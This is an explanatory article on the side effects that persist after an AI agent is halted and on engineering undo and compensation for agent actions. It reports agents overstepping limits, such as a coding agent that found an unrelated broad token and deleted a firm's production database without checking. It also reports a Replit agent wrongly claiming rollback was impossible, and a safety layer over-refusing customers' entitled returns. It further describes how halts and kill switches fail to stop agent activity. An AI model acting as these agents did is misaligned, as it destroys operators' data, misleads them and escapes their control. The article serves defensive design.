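# Side effects that persist after a software agent is halted

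## What a halt stops and what it leaves behind

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools that, for example, run commands, edit files or call other companies' services. Firms use agents to write and deploy code, manage servers, update records and answer correspondence. An operator can halt an agent in a moment, which stops it from choosing further actions, but its earlier work remains in effect. Code it deployed keeps running, jobs it scheduled start on time, and a key it issued still opens the same systems.

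A persistent effect is anything the agent started, created, changed or sent that remains or continues after the halt. Remediation is all the work done after the halt to remove, offset or repair such effects. In practice, much of this work falls to the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent in its own operations, because the accounts, servers and records belong to it. The developer is whoever made the model or the agent. How much work remains depends partly on where the halt takes effect.

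### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." To act, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a request to run a command or send an email. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, executes the request, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model, which either makes further calls or writes a closing message. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn could include hundreds of calls. Bolin says the main output is usually the code that the agent has written or edited on the user's machine.

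Most tool calls that matter here involve an outside system as well as the model and the harness. Suppose the model requests a new server. The harness passes the request to a cloud provider, which starts the server, records it, and begins charging for it. The harness receives only a few lines of text with the server's name and address. From then on, the server doesn't need the model or the harness. Its existence depends on the provider's records, which would not change if an operator deleted the agent and its entire conversation.

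The parts of an agent may also run on different machines. Anthropic runs calls to some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, sometimes several in a row within one request, so the deployer has no process there to kill. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted service separates the harness, the sandbox (a closed environment in which the model's code runs) and the session log of everything that has happened, so that each can fail without taking down the others. This separation makes the service more reliable, but it also means that no single switch stops every part of the agent.

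### Five places to stop

An operator can halt an agent at the model, the harness, the programs and other agents the harness has started, the agent's access to its tools, or the outside systems. Roughly, a halt at a later point in this sequence affects more of the agent's finished work, but less of the machinery there belongs to the operator.

Inference is the computation that produces the model's next response, and without it the agent makes no new choices. Gulf News' opinion piece *AI's kill switch* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to cut agents off from the infrastructure that runs their models, and restrict network access too. The centre also advises deployers to keep agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference separate where they can, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls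 for Agentic AI Systems*. That separation should make it easier to cut one off without waiting for the others. But a model can put several tool calls into one response, and a harness that has already received them can execute them after the model is cut off. Telling the model to stop is weaker still, since the order reaches it as one more piece of text. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* notes that such an order does little while the tools still work.

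Stopping the harness prevents further calls but does not always stop the call in progress. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Each test, run without a model, started a tool, cancelled the run, and logged whether the tool's effect occurred after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. In all five Python frameworks, it did when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that lets the main loop continue during a slow operation. Cancelling ends the loop's wait for the thread but does not stop the thread itself. Tools written in a style that Python can interrupt stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. In the sixth framework, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even tools written in that style finished their work after the cancellation.

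Khan describes the damage as one unfinished action per case and ranks the fault below others in the same study, which is fair, though that action may be a payment. The programs are the smallest that could show the fault and ran on particular releases from mid-2026, so they establish that it exists but not how often it occurs. In-flight work consists of operations that have been started or sent but have not finished when the halt comes. Killing the whole operating-system process would stop its threads, but not a request that has already left the machine.

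A harness that has stopped may also be replaced. In Anthropic's hosted design, a new one can read the session log and resume from the last event, which is useful after a crash but unwanted after a halt. The sandbox can be replaced too. If it fails while the model and harness are still running, the harness reports the failure to the model as an error, and the model can ask for a new sandbox. Restarts can also repeat earlier work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what agents retain between runs, describes how restoring an agent from a saved point can cause an irreversible action to happen twice. The model words its requests slightly differently the second time, so outside systems treat them as new.

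Child processes (programs that an agent launches) and sub-agents (other agents to which it hands part of a task) can also keep running after the agent is halted. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agents ran molecular simulations on a computing cluster and a supervising program could signal them to pause or terminate. The signals reached the agent but not its simulation, because the program managing the simulation ran in a separate operating-system session. The supervisor now signals the whole process tree, meaning the agent, everything it started and everything those programs started in turn. This would still miss a job that the agent has submitted to a separate scheduler, or a task that another agent has accepted on another machine.

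Halting an agent can also set off new activity. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, notes that a program may start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Whoever halts the agent has to know about that task and disable it first. Lu is writing about agents under test, but operations teams deliberately use the same mechanism to start a standby when a service stops sending its signal.

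Removing an agent's access to tools can restrain programs that have survived other methods of halting it. Agents reach outside systems with credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder act on a system. An operator can revoke these or block the network. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells an "AI Kill Switch" that, according to DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch*, stops the running agent, prevents a relaunch on chosen machines and removes the agent's access to the company's network. The agent's credentials may remain valid after this, and a copy of a key may work from any other machine, so someone has to revoke each key with the provider that accepts it, as IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* advises.

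An agent's access tends to be stored separately from the agent. Anthropic's hosted service keeps many tokens in a vault outside the sandbox and never shows them to the harness. This helps protect the tokens from theft, but it also leaves them in place when the harness ends. The instructions from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for removing its DevOps Agent list the agent's workspace, two access roles and certain access policies as separate things to delete. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026), an article by a vendor of compliance software, suggests comparing when the agent's identity was disabled with when anything last acted under it. If the second time is later, some of the agent's work is still going on, regardless of what the dashboard shows.

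To deal with what the agent has already done, staff have to act in every system it has touched, by cancelling the job, pausing the queue or shutting down the server. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction. After the agent stops, the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped, and any wrong entries in customer records stay wrong until somebody corrects them. Lu warns that shutdown may not undo the effect when the system belongs to another organisation.

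Some affected systems are easy to overlook, such as a tool registry that several agents share. In an example from *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), one agent registers a date-formatting tool in a shared registry, and a preference for one date format stays there with it. A second agent later calls the tool by name, expects the American month-day order, gets the other format and produces a wrong analysis. The standard log shows only a successful tool call.

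### Three kinds of persistent effect

The order in which to address effects depends partly on what each one does if left alone. Some effects keep acting. A scheduled job runs again, a server adds to the bill, or faulty code mishandles the next customer. The loss grows over time, often at a rate one can calculate.

Other effects do harm only if something later makes use of them. A forgotten key, or an opening in a firewall (the filter that determines which network traffic may reach a system), may sit unused for months before an intruder or a program that the agent left behind exploits it. The loss depends on who or what finds them and when, which is hard to estimate, so an absence of damage so far is a poor reason to leave either in place. *Always-On Agents* found almost no work on expiring an agent's tokens once its authority lapses, or on tracing which credential permitted which effect.

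Some changes, such as a deleted record or an email in someone's inbox, remain as they are after the halt. Most of the direct harm has happened by then, but delay still complicates repair, because people go on working with the altered data and a later repair has to take account of what they did. Whether an effect is still active doesn't determine whether anyone can undo it. A job that runs every night may take seconds to delete, while a delivered email can't be recalled.

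The boundaries are not sharp. A wrong customer record is inert until a billing program reads it. Harm can also come from work that a halted agent no longer does, even if it left nothing harmful behind. Help Net Security describes an agent that kept a customer record current and a renewal system that read the record every Monday. After the agent is halted, the next quotes are based on stale data.

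### An example: the shop's operations agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an operations agent that can deploy code, rent servers, change settings and write to suppliers. The staff notice odd behaviour and halt the agent at 14:00. The halt stops it from making further choices, but ten side effects of its earlier actions remain.

| What the agent left | Position at 14:00 | If nobody acts | Kind of effect |
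|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Live since 13:20 | The shop runs on the new code | Keeps acting |
| Nightly job | On the schedule | It runs tonight and every night after | Keeps acting |
| Queued messages | 400 waiting; another program handles 20 a minute | The queue is empty at 14:20 | Keeps acting |
| Six servers | Running at $3 an hour each | $18 an hour, or $432 a day | Keeps acting |
| The agent's own session token | Issued at 11:00 for 12 hours | It works until 23:00 | Open to later use |
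| Access key that the agent created | Active | It works until someone revokes it | Open to later use |
| Firewall rule | Open to the internet | It stays open | Open to later use |
| Software package | Public since 13:30 | Others can go on installing it | Open to later use |
| Database rows | 1,800 altered, 240 of them since edited by staff | The other 1,560 keep the agent's values until somebody edits them | Remains |
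| Emails to suppliers | 35 sent | Suppliers may rely on them | Remains |

The staff would not have this table at 14:00. They would have to piece it together from the records of the cloud provider, the code repository, the mail system and other systems, while the queue drains at 20 messages a minute. The list could also grow after the halt. The token is valid for another nine hours and the key for longer, so any program or person with a copy of either could add an eleventh entry. Some entries may also depend on others in ways the table does not show. For instance, the nightly job may log in with the new access key, and the code deployed at 13:20 may depend on the altered rows.

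## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

What the shop's staff arranged before the agent ran largely determines how many of the ten effects they can clear up. They can restore the old database rows if they saved them, and they can still stop the latest emails if the mail program holds messages for ten minutes. An operator can check for such safeguards in advance and give each tool call one of three labels. A call is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, for example by setting a changed option back to its recorded value. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but a further action can offset its result, as when the shop cancels an order and pays a fee. It is irreversible if no available step can undo or adequately offset it.

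### Where the classes come from

Jim Gray (1981) made a similar distinction for database transactions, which are groups of actions that must either all take effect or leave no trace. He sorted the actions by what the system has to do if the transaction fails. It can ignore an unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo a protected action, such as changing a record. It cannot undo a real action. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile, for which one can only compensate. His real actions therefore include both the compensable and the irreversible calls of an agent.

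Gray's *The Transaction Concept* requires real actions, meaning those that cannot be undone, to wait until the transaction has committed and its outcome is final. This works when one system keeps all the old values and decides when to commit. But an agent's tool calls usually take effect in separate systems, each as soon as it succeeds, so an operator never has a point at which all of them can still be cancelled.

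Later research on flexible transactions dealt with tasks that run across several independent databases. It distinguished compensatable steps, which a later step can offset, from retriable steps, which will succeed eventually if the system keeps trying. A pivot step is neither. Once it has committed, the only way is forward, so the safe order is to put compensatable steps before the pivot and retriable steps after it. An agent booking a trip should reserve the refundable hotel room, then buy the non-refundable ticket, then file the itinerary. If the purchase fails, it can cancel the room. (Sagas, which pair each step with a compensating one, build on the same idea.)

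Research on crash recovery addresses a related problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, classifies ways to return a failed program to a saved state, using either checkpoints alone or checkpoints and a log of later events. None of these methods can reverse the effects of a message sent to the "outside world", such as a printer or a customer. Before sending one, the program must therefore ensure it will never have to return to a point before the message. Researchers call this the output commit problem, and solving it can delay the message. Agents face the same problem, which is why one restored from a saved point may send an email twice.

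### Four questions to ask before a call runs

Someone has to answer four questions about each call. The answers should come from the affected systems, since the agent's account may be wrong.

1. Did anyone save the earlier state, in a place the call itself cannot reach?
2. Who controls the affected system, and would they carry out the undo step?
3. How long does the undo window last, compared with the time staff usually need to notice a mistake?
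4. Has anyone seen the result or acted on it, or will they before the window closes?

A call is reversible only if all four answers are favourable. If any answer is unfavourable, but staff can name a step that would offset the result and can accept the remaining loss, the call is compensable. Otherwise it is irreversible. An unknown answer should count as unfavourable. The table applies the questions to some hard cases at the shop, with invented time limits.

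| Call | Earlier state | Who controls the system | Undo window | Seen or acted on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an unused database after copying it elsewhere | Saved exactly | Shop | 30 days | No | Reversible |
| Delete the orders database, with last night's backup elsewhere | Saved up to 02:00 | Shop | 6 days | Orders stop | Compensable |
| Delete the orders database, with the only backup on the same disk | Lost with the disk | Cloud provider | None | Orders stop | Irreversible |
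| Send an email that waits in the outbox | Draft kept | Shop | 10 minutes | No | Reversible |
| Send an email that leaves at once | Draft kept | Recipient | None | Probably | Compensable at best |
| Replace a key, with the old one suspended for a day | Old key kept | Shop | 24 hours | No program uses it | Reversible |
| Replace a key and destroy the old one | Lost | Shop | None | Programs using it fail | Compensable |
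| Read a confidential customer file | Unchanged | Shop, but the model provider receives the text | None | Yes | Irreversible |

A backup does not by itself make a deletion reversible. The cloud provider Railway documents daily backups that are kept for six days. A deletion shortly before the next backup would lose almost a day of orders, which staff would have to re-enter from payment records. If nobody noticed for a week, the daily backups from before the deletion would be gone too.

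Replacing a key is usually compensable because staff can issue another one and update the programs that need it, though this does not recover the requests that failed in the meantime. It is irreversible if the old key was the only way to decrypt some data. A simple test is most likely to miss file reads, since they change nothing in the shop's systems. But reading a file adds its text to the conversation and sends it to the company that runs the model. The shop can delete its own copy and ask the provider to do the same, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

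Whether an action can be undone depends on the particular call and when it is made, so giving each tool a single label is not enough. A tool that runs commands can list some files or delete a database, depending on the command. The state of the system also matters. Moving a file is normally easy to reverse, but Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent built on Google's Gemini that destroyed a user's files by moving them. The agent had tried to create a folder, failed, and continued as if it had succeeded, then moved the files one by one to the folder that did not exist.

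An action's label can also become outdated. If the shop saved the old values of its altered rows, every change was reversible at first, but restoring the 240 rows that staff have since edited would now erase their work. The harness should therefore work out the label just before it executes the call, and store with it the undo step, the person who can carry it out and the deadline for doing so.

### The PocketOS deletion

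PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane. Crane writes that the agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. It searched for a way to do this and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request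 to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the provider instructions. There was no confirmation step, and the deletion took nine seconds.

All four questions would have had worrying answers. The volume's backups were stored on the volume and disappeared with it, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. Railway controlled the system, and the API offered no undo window. The rental firms needed the data the next morning, a Saturday, when drivers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were.

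ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the agent, when asked afterwards for an explanation, wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model writes such an explanation after the action, so it may not describe what caused it. If the agent did guess, it misclassified the loss of a live database as a harmless change to a test system.

Reports on the recovery conflict. In his first post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had restored the three-month-old copy and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) goes further, saying Railway's early messages indicated that it could not recover the data. On the Sunday, Crane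 announced that he had the data back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, for ABC News, that both Crane and Railway's chief executive put the recovery at 30 minutes. The accounts are easier to reconcile because the executive counted the 30 minutes from his contact with Crane, about two days after the deletion.

The restored data came from "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site even for customers who have not set up their own backups. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also spread to the backup records, so the backups looked unavailable on screen. He says PocketOS has all its data again, while Tom's Hardware writes "apparently in full". It would still have been right to label the deletion "irreversible"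 beforehand, because Crane did not know this copy existed, could not restore it himself, and had no promise that Railway would.

Railway's staff already knew that the consequences of deleting a volume depended on how it was deleted. Eleven days earlier, a customer who had deleted the wrong production volume through the API asked for help on the company's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery window in the documentation applied only to deletions made through the dashboard, the web page where people manage their accounts. The reply did not mention disaster backups.

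After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to its API. *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would now be soft-deleted, with their data kept for 48 hours before removal. Abdelwahab adds that the company now delays deletion of the backups too. This is a real improvement, but a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would still be removed on Sunday afternoon, before many businesses have looked at their systems.

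Soft deletion has drawbacks and can fail. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user could not reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another user reattached a soft-deleted volume. Railway listed it as ready but also as due for deletion on 23 July, and the user could not access the data, which was only development data. Staff should test an undo step before relying on it to label an action as reversible.

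### Graded scores

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the three labels with a score from 0 to 1, which can distinguish a compensable action that costs a few dollars to offset from one that costs thousands. For every tool that changes something, a person writes down in advance what would undo it, with a weight *w* for how confident they are. An exact inverse scores *w*. An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds at that moment and 0 otherwise. A compensating action scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee. Tools that use something up for good, or that have an effect outside the system, score 0.

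Before a call runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives the sequence π the score of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating action with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81, so the call runs. If the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.72 and POLAR refuses the call.

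Kang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They used six models, none of them a frontier system, and ran 50 tasks three times for each combination of model, business and safety method. They measured task reward, which reflects how well the agent did its job. POLAR raised the average reward in 8 of the 18 pairings of model and business. The clearest gains were at the airline, where the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18, though the two stronger ones got worse. At the retailer, five of the six models scored lower with POLAR, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213. This may be because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request. It blocked that model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times.

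It is also doubtful that the scores caused the gains. In a separate test with one model in the airline setting, the researchers allowed only exact inverses as ways to undo a change. The airline's tools had none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The model still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full scoring. Kang and colleagues accept that they have not shown an advantage over refusing everything, and that reward does not measure prevented harm.

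The results are also sensitive to the cut-off. In logged airline decisions where POLAR had candidates to score, every decision had at least one candidate that passed at 0.50, but only 36.6% of decisions had one that passed at 0.80. A single score hides the reason for a refusal. A score of 0.72 may mean that the curator is fairly sure about a sizeable loss, or unsure whether an exact inverse works, and staff would respond differently to each. Most deployers would probably find a fixed label more useful, with the expected loss and the uncertainty written beside it.

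### Wrong labels and human approval

A label that is too lenient lets through an irreversible call, and PocketOS was lucky in that respect. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a similar accident in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. In POLAR, such a call may pass if the curator lists a tool's inverse but forgets its irreversible effect. When staff find a wrong label, they should correct it and look for earlier calls that ran under it.

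An overly strict label blocks useful work, as at the simulated retailer, and can also prevent a recovery. Vanlightly reports that an agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. Staff should be cautious before making a call labeled "irreversible", but after a loss they should still ask every provider what copies it holds.

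Irreversible calls and calls with an unanswered question should wait for human approval. Compensable calls should wait if the remaining loss is large or falls on someone outside the company. Any call that deletes backups or logs or shortens an undo window should also wait, because it can make other actions irreversible. Reading confidential data needs approval in advance, perhaps for a whole set of files at once. Reversible calls can run without approval, since people who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests a day will soon stop reading them.

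Changing a call is often easier than asking a person to approve it. The harness can copy the database before a deletion or hold an email for ten minutes, and the call may then qualify as reversible. Abdelwahab gives the same advice: "make the destructive thing slow."

When an action needs approval, the agent must not be able to supply it. Crane suggests that a person type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. One version of POLAR instead searches the user's recent messages for words of consent, but its developers have not validated this method, and it may count a refusal as consent. The provider should enforce the check as well as the harness, since an agent that finds a powerful token can send a request that the harness does not recognise as a deletion. The person approving needs to see which resource the call affects, how old the newest separate copy is and when the undo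 window closes. For PocketOS, the request would have shown a production volume, a copy three months old and no undo window.

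## Building compensation into an agent's tools

Labelling a call "compensable" helps only if the offsetting step is ready when staff need it. If the shop's agent made forty calls before the halt, staff shouldn't have to work out forty undo steps at 14:00 while the message queue drains. Programmers can prepare these steps when they build the tools. They pair each tool that changes something with one that offsets the change, and log every use of the first so that a program can later run the second. Database researchers worked out this method almost forty years ago.

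### How a saga works

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, were concerned with database transactions that take hours or days. A transaction normally locks the records it uses until it ends, so a long one holds up everybody else. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. They called the sequence a saga. For each step, a programmer also writes a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn, which offsets the step after it has finished. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either every step finishes:

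T1, T2, …, Tn

or the first *j* steps finish and their compensations run, normally from the latest back to the earliest:

T1, …, T*j*, C*j*, …, C1

The drawback of this is that other programs can read and use the result of T1 while T2 is still running. C1 therefore has to work even if things have changed since T1 finished.

To keep the guarantee after a crash, the system needs a durable log, a record on disk of when each step starts and ends. After the crash, the system reads the log and either runs the compensations for the finished steps (backward recovery) or carries out the remaining steps from the last saved point (forward recovery). Forward recovery suits steps that will probably succeed if retried.

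If a saga only handles failures, its last step needs no compensation, because the saga has succeeded once that step finishes. *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas*, a blog post from the workflow software vendor Temporal, gives code for making breakfast. The code can put the bowl away and return the cereal to its box, but it has no compensation for adding the milk, which is the last step. But an agent's last step needs a compensation where possible, because staff may discover at 14:00 that a task the agent completed at noon was a mistake.

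A database programmer writes down T1 to Tn in advance, but an agent often picks each step after seeing the result of the previous one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer writing the recovery code by hand would have to anticipate every path the agent might take. The harness therefore has to build the log as the agent works. After a halt, that log contains what the agent did but usually not what it would have done next, so forward recovery requires either a written plan or staff who can tell what remains.

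### A task halted after its third step

Suppose the shop's agent is moving the order-tracking page to a new server. The move takes four steps, and an operator halts the agent after the third.

| Step | Action | Compensation | Log at the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Rent a server | C1: delete that server | Finished |
| T2 | Open the firewall so that the internet can reach the server | C2: delete that rule | Finished |
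| T3 | Schedule a job that copies customers' orders to the server every five minutes | C3: delete that job | Finished |
| T4 | Send the page's visitors to the new server | C4: send them back to the old one | No entry |

The shop is now worse off than if the agent had never started. It pays $3 an hour for a server that no customer uses, and every five minutes the job puts more customer data on a machine that anyone on the internet can reach. Staff could recover forward by carrying out T4, which makes sense if the shop wanted the move and the first three steps look right. But staff who halted the agent because it behaved oddly would probably choose backward recovery and run C3, C2 and C1. They wouldn't need C4, because T4 never ran.

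If the log recorded the start of T4 but not its end, nobody could tell from it whether visitors were already going to the new server. Someone would have to check the traffic settings before choosing.

### Order, repetition and the log

C2 should run first, or at the same time as C3, because the open firewall is more urgent than the copying job. Strict reverse order would delete the copying job before closing the firewall. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for cloud programmers, likewise advises starting with the data store most sensitive to inconsistency, and notes that some undo steps can run in parallel.

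The compensations can run in any order that respects the dependencies between the steps. C1 has to wait for C3, because once the server is gone, the provider may give its address to another customer, and the job would then try to send the shop's orders there. If nobody has recorded the dependencies, reverse order is a sensible default, since later steps may rely on earlier ones but rarely the other way round.

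A recovery program will sometimes have to run a compensation twice. It may send the provider a request to delete the firewall rule and lose the connection before the reply arrives. It then has to send the request again, because the rule may still be there. Compensations must therefore be idempotent, meaning that running one twice has the same result as running it once. "Delete rule 12" is idempotent if the program treats the reply "no such rule" as success, but running "Delete the newest rule" twice could remove a rule that somebody else had added.

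Payments need an extra safeguard, usually an idempotency key, a reference number that lets the bank recognise a repeated request. Many tools have no such protection. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover, lists whether each of its workflows has it. An international wire transfer accepts a key, but renewing a customer's service contract, posting a dividend to a bank ledger and paging an engineer have no equivalent. When a tool lacks this protection, the recovery program should look up the current state before it repeats anything.

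The log of compensations has to survive when the agent is halted. If a harness keeps it only in memory, it disappears when an operator kills the process, which is when staff need it. The agent's conversation is a poor substitute, even if it survives. *Always-On Agents* warns that when agents summarize their past work, they can drop the exact identifier that a later action requires. A summary such as "Rented a server for the tracking page" doesn't identify which of sixty servers a cleanup program should delete.

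The harness should therefore write the log to a separate store, using an account that can add entries but not change or remove them. Before each call, it should record the tool, the arguments, the compensation and a reference that it generates and attaches to the request. After the call, it should add whatever the provider returned, such as the server's ID. If the harness stops before adding this, the recovery program can search the provider's records for the reference. Temporal's breakfast code also registers each compensation before the step it offsets. Its function for putting the bowl away has "IfPresent" in its name because the function may run even if the bowl was never taken out.

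### Who should run the compensations

To have the halted agent carry out the compensation, an operator would have to end the halt and restore the agent's access, and whatever made it misbehave may still be there. The agent's conversation contains the history of the task, but models are also unreliable at this work. Perera and colleagues argue that failures and retries make the conversation more complex, which makes mistakes more likely.

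A separate recovery program can read the log and run the prepared compensations without a model. It behaves the same way every time, and staff can test it in advance. It needs its own credentials, because the agent's should stop working at the halt. These credentials should permit only the compensations, or the recovery program could delete any of the shop's servers, just as the agent could. The program's main weakness is that it can only do what somebody prepared. If a colleague has started using the new server in the meantime, C1 will still delete it unless a programmer included a check for this.

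People handle such surprises much better, though they are slow and make mistakes when they repeat a task forty times. Microsoft recommends alerting a person when the system can't recover from a failed step, and giving them as much information as possible about the cause. It also leaves some decisions to people from the start. In its travel website example, if a hotel has no room after the customer has booked the flights, the customer should decide whether to take another hotel or cancel everything.

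The shop should probably have a person choose between forward and backward recovery, have the program run the compensations, and have a person take over any that fail.

### How often every compensation succeeds

Suppose a halted task needs eight compensations, and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight succeed is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

so about one clean-up in three would leave something behind. Retries improve this a great deal if a failed attempt makes the next one no more likely to fail. With three attempts, a compensation fails only if all three do, which has a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125. The chance that all eight succeed is then

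(1 − 0.000125)⁸ ≈ 0.999

But some failures are permanent, and retrying can't fix them. The recovery program may lack a permission, the undo window may have closed, or the provider may have no way to cancel that type of order. If all the failures are like this, the third attempt fails for the same reason as the first, and the chance that all eight compensations succeed remains 66%. Even if just one compensation in a hundred can never succeed, that chance is at most 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92, however often the program tries.

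Failures may not be independent either. An outage at the cloud provider could block all eight compensations at once, and three attempts within the same minute would be little better than one. The recovery program should retry after timeouts, waiting longer each time, but pass an outright refusal to a person immediately. It should also continue with any compensation that does not depend on the failed one.

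### Systems that hold effects back

Few agent systems have mechanisms of this kind. *Always-On Agents*, which covers 435 works, calls rollback "the rarest capability", though it presents its collection as a map of the field, not a full census. The systems that have them either delay an agent's effects until a person or program has checked them, or let the effects happen and compensate afterwards. Several do both.

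*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) places an adapter between the agent and each tool. The adapter specifies what each call affects and whether it is reversible. Atomix runs reversible calls at once and records how to compensate them. It delays calls that can wait, such as some writes to local files, and holds irreversible ones, such as emails, while telling the agent that they are queued. All the calls for one piece of work form a transaction. If the transaction commits, Atomix releases the held calls. If it aborts, Atomix discards them and compensates the others.

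Several agents may be working on the same customer order, so Atomix also has to decide when a commit is safe. It gives each transaction T a number, *e*(T), that fixes its place in the sequence. For each resource *r*, such as an order, it keeps a second number, the frontier, which rises to *e* only after every transaction numbered below *e* that touches *r* has finished. T may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(T), for every resource *r* that T has read or changed

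For example, if transaction 5 is cancelling an order, transaction 7 can't email the customer a delivery date until 5 has finished. If 5 changed something that 7 had already read, 7 aborts and tries again.

The main test used 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the model. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, such as losing the reply after the tool had acted. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks with no leftover or duplicate effects. Six alternatives, including one that used saga-style compensation, did so on 0 to 7% of the tasks. A seventh, which restores a saved state and replays the work, did so on 53%, but 30 tasks are too few to show whether Atomix is better. The researchers wrote all seven alternatives themselves, so the results may not apply to commercial products built on the same ideas.

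In 500 trials where no email should have gone out, Atomix sent none, while replay sent 200 and saga-style compensation sent 400. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails, Atomix sent 300, so the protection depends heavily on whoever writes the adapter labeling them correctly.

The researchers also made some compensations fail to test whether Atomix would detect it. Atomix correctly separated clean results from unresolved ones in all 600 trials at each failure rate. With this check switched off, it reported 36 of 600 transactions as clean although some effects remained. This may be the study's most useful result for remediation, since staff can repair a leftover effect only if they know about it.

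None of these experiments halted an agent deliberately. The closest were unit tests that killed the process 50 times at each of four points around a logged effect, with no duplicated effects. That is good evidence that a restart won't repeat a finished action, at least in one process with a local database. The tests don't show whether anything compensates the unfinished transactions of an agent that never restarts. In Atomix's design, a crash can leave transactions waiting. The held emails would stay unsent, but a rented server would stay rented until something aborted the transaction.

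*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds back changes to the agent's own workspace. File edits go into a shadow copy that the agent can read, leaving the real files unchanged, and messages go into an outbox. Cordon tracks which results fed into which later actions, so it can detect, for example, that a chat message derives from a log containing a secret key. It checks the combined changes, then either applies the edits and releases the messages or discards both.

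The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows whose risks appear only across several steps, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapters modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the type of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

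A smaller test is more relevant to clean-up. It had 15 trials across five scripted tasks in which a step goes wrong and the system has to undo it, with no model involved. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left no changed files, and the task could resume every time. The usual alternative is Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Its restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores files it was not already tracking, and the task could never resume. A Git reset that also deletes untracked files passed 12 of the 15 trials, failing where the agent had changed file permissions.

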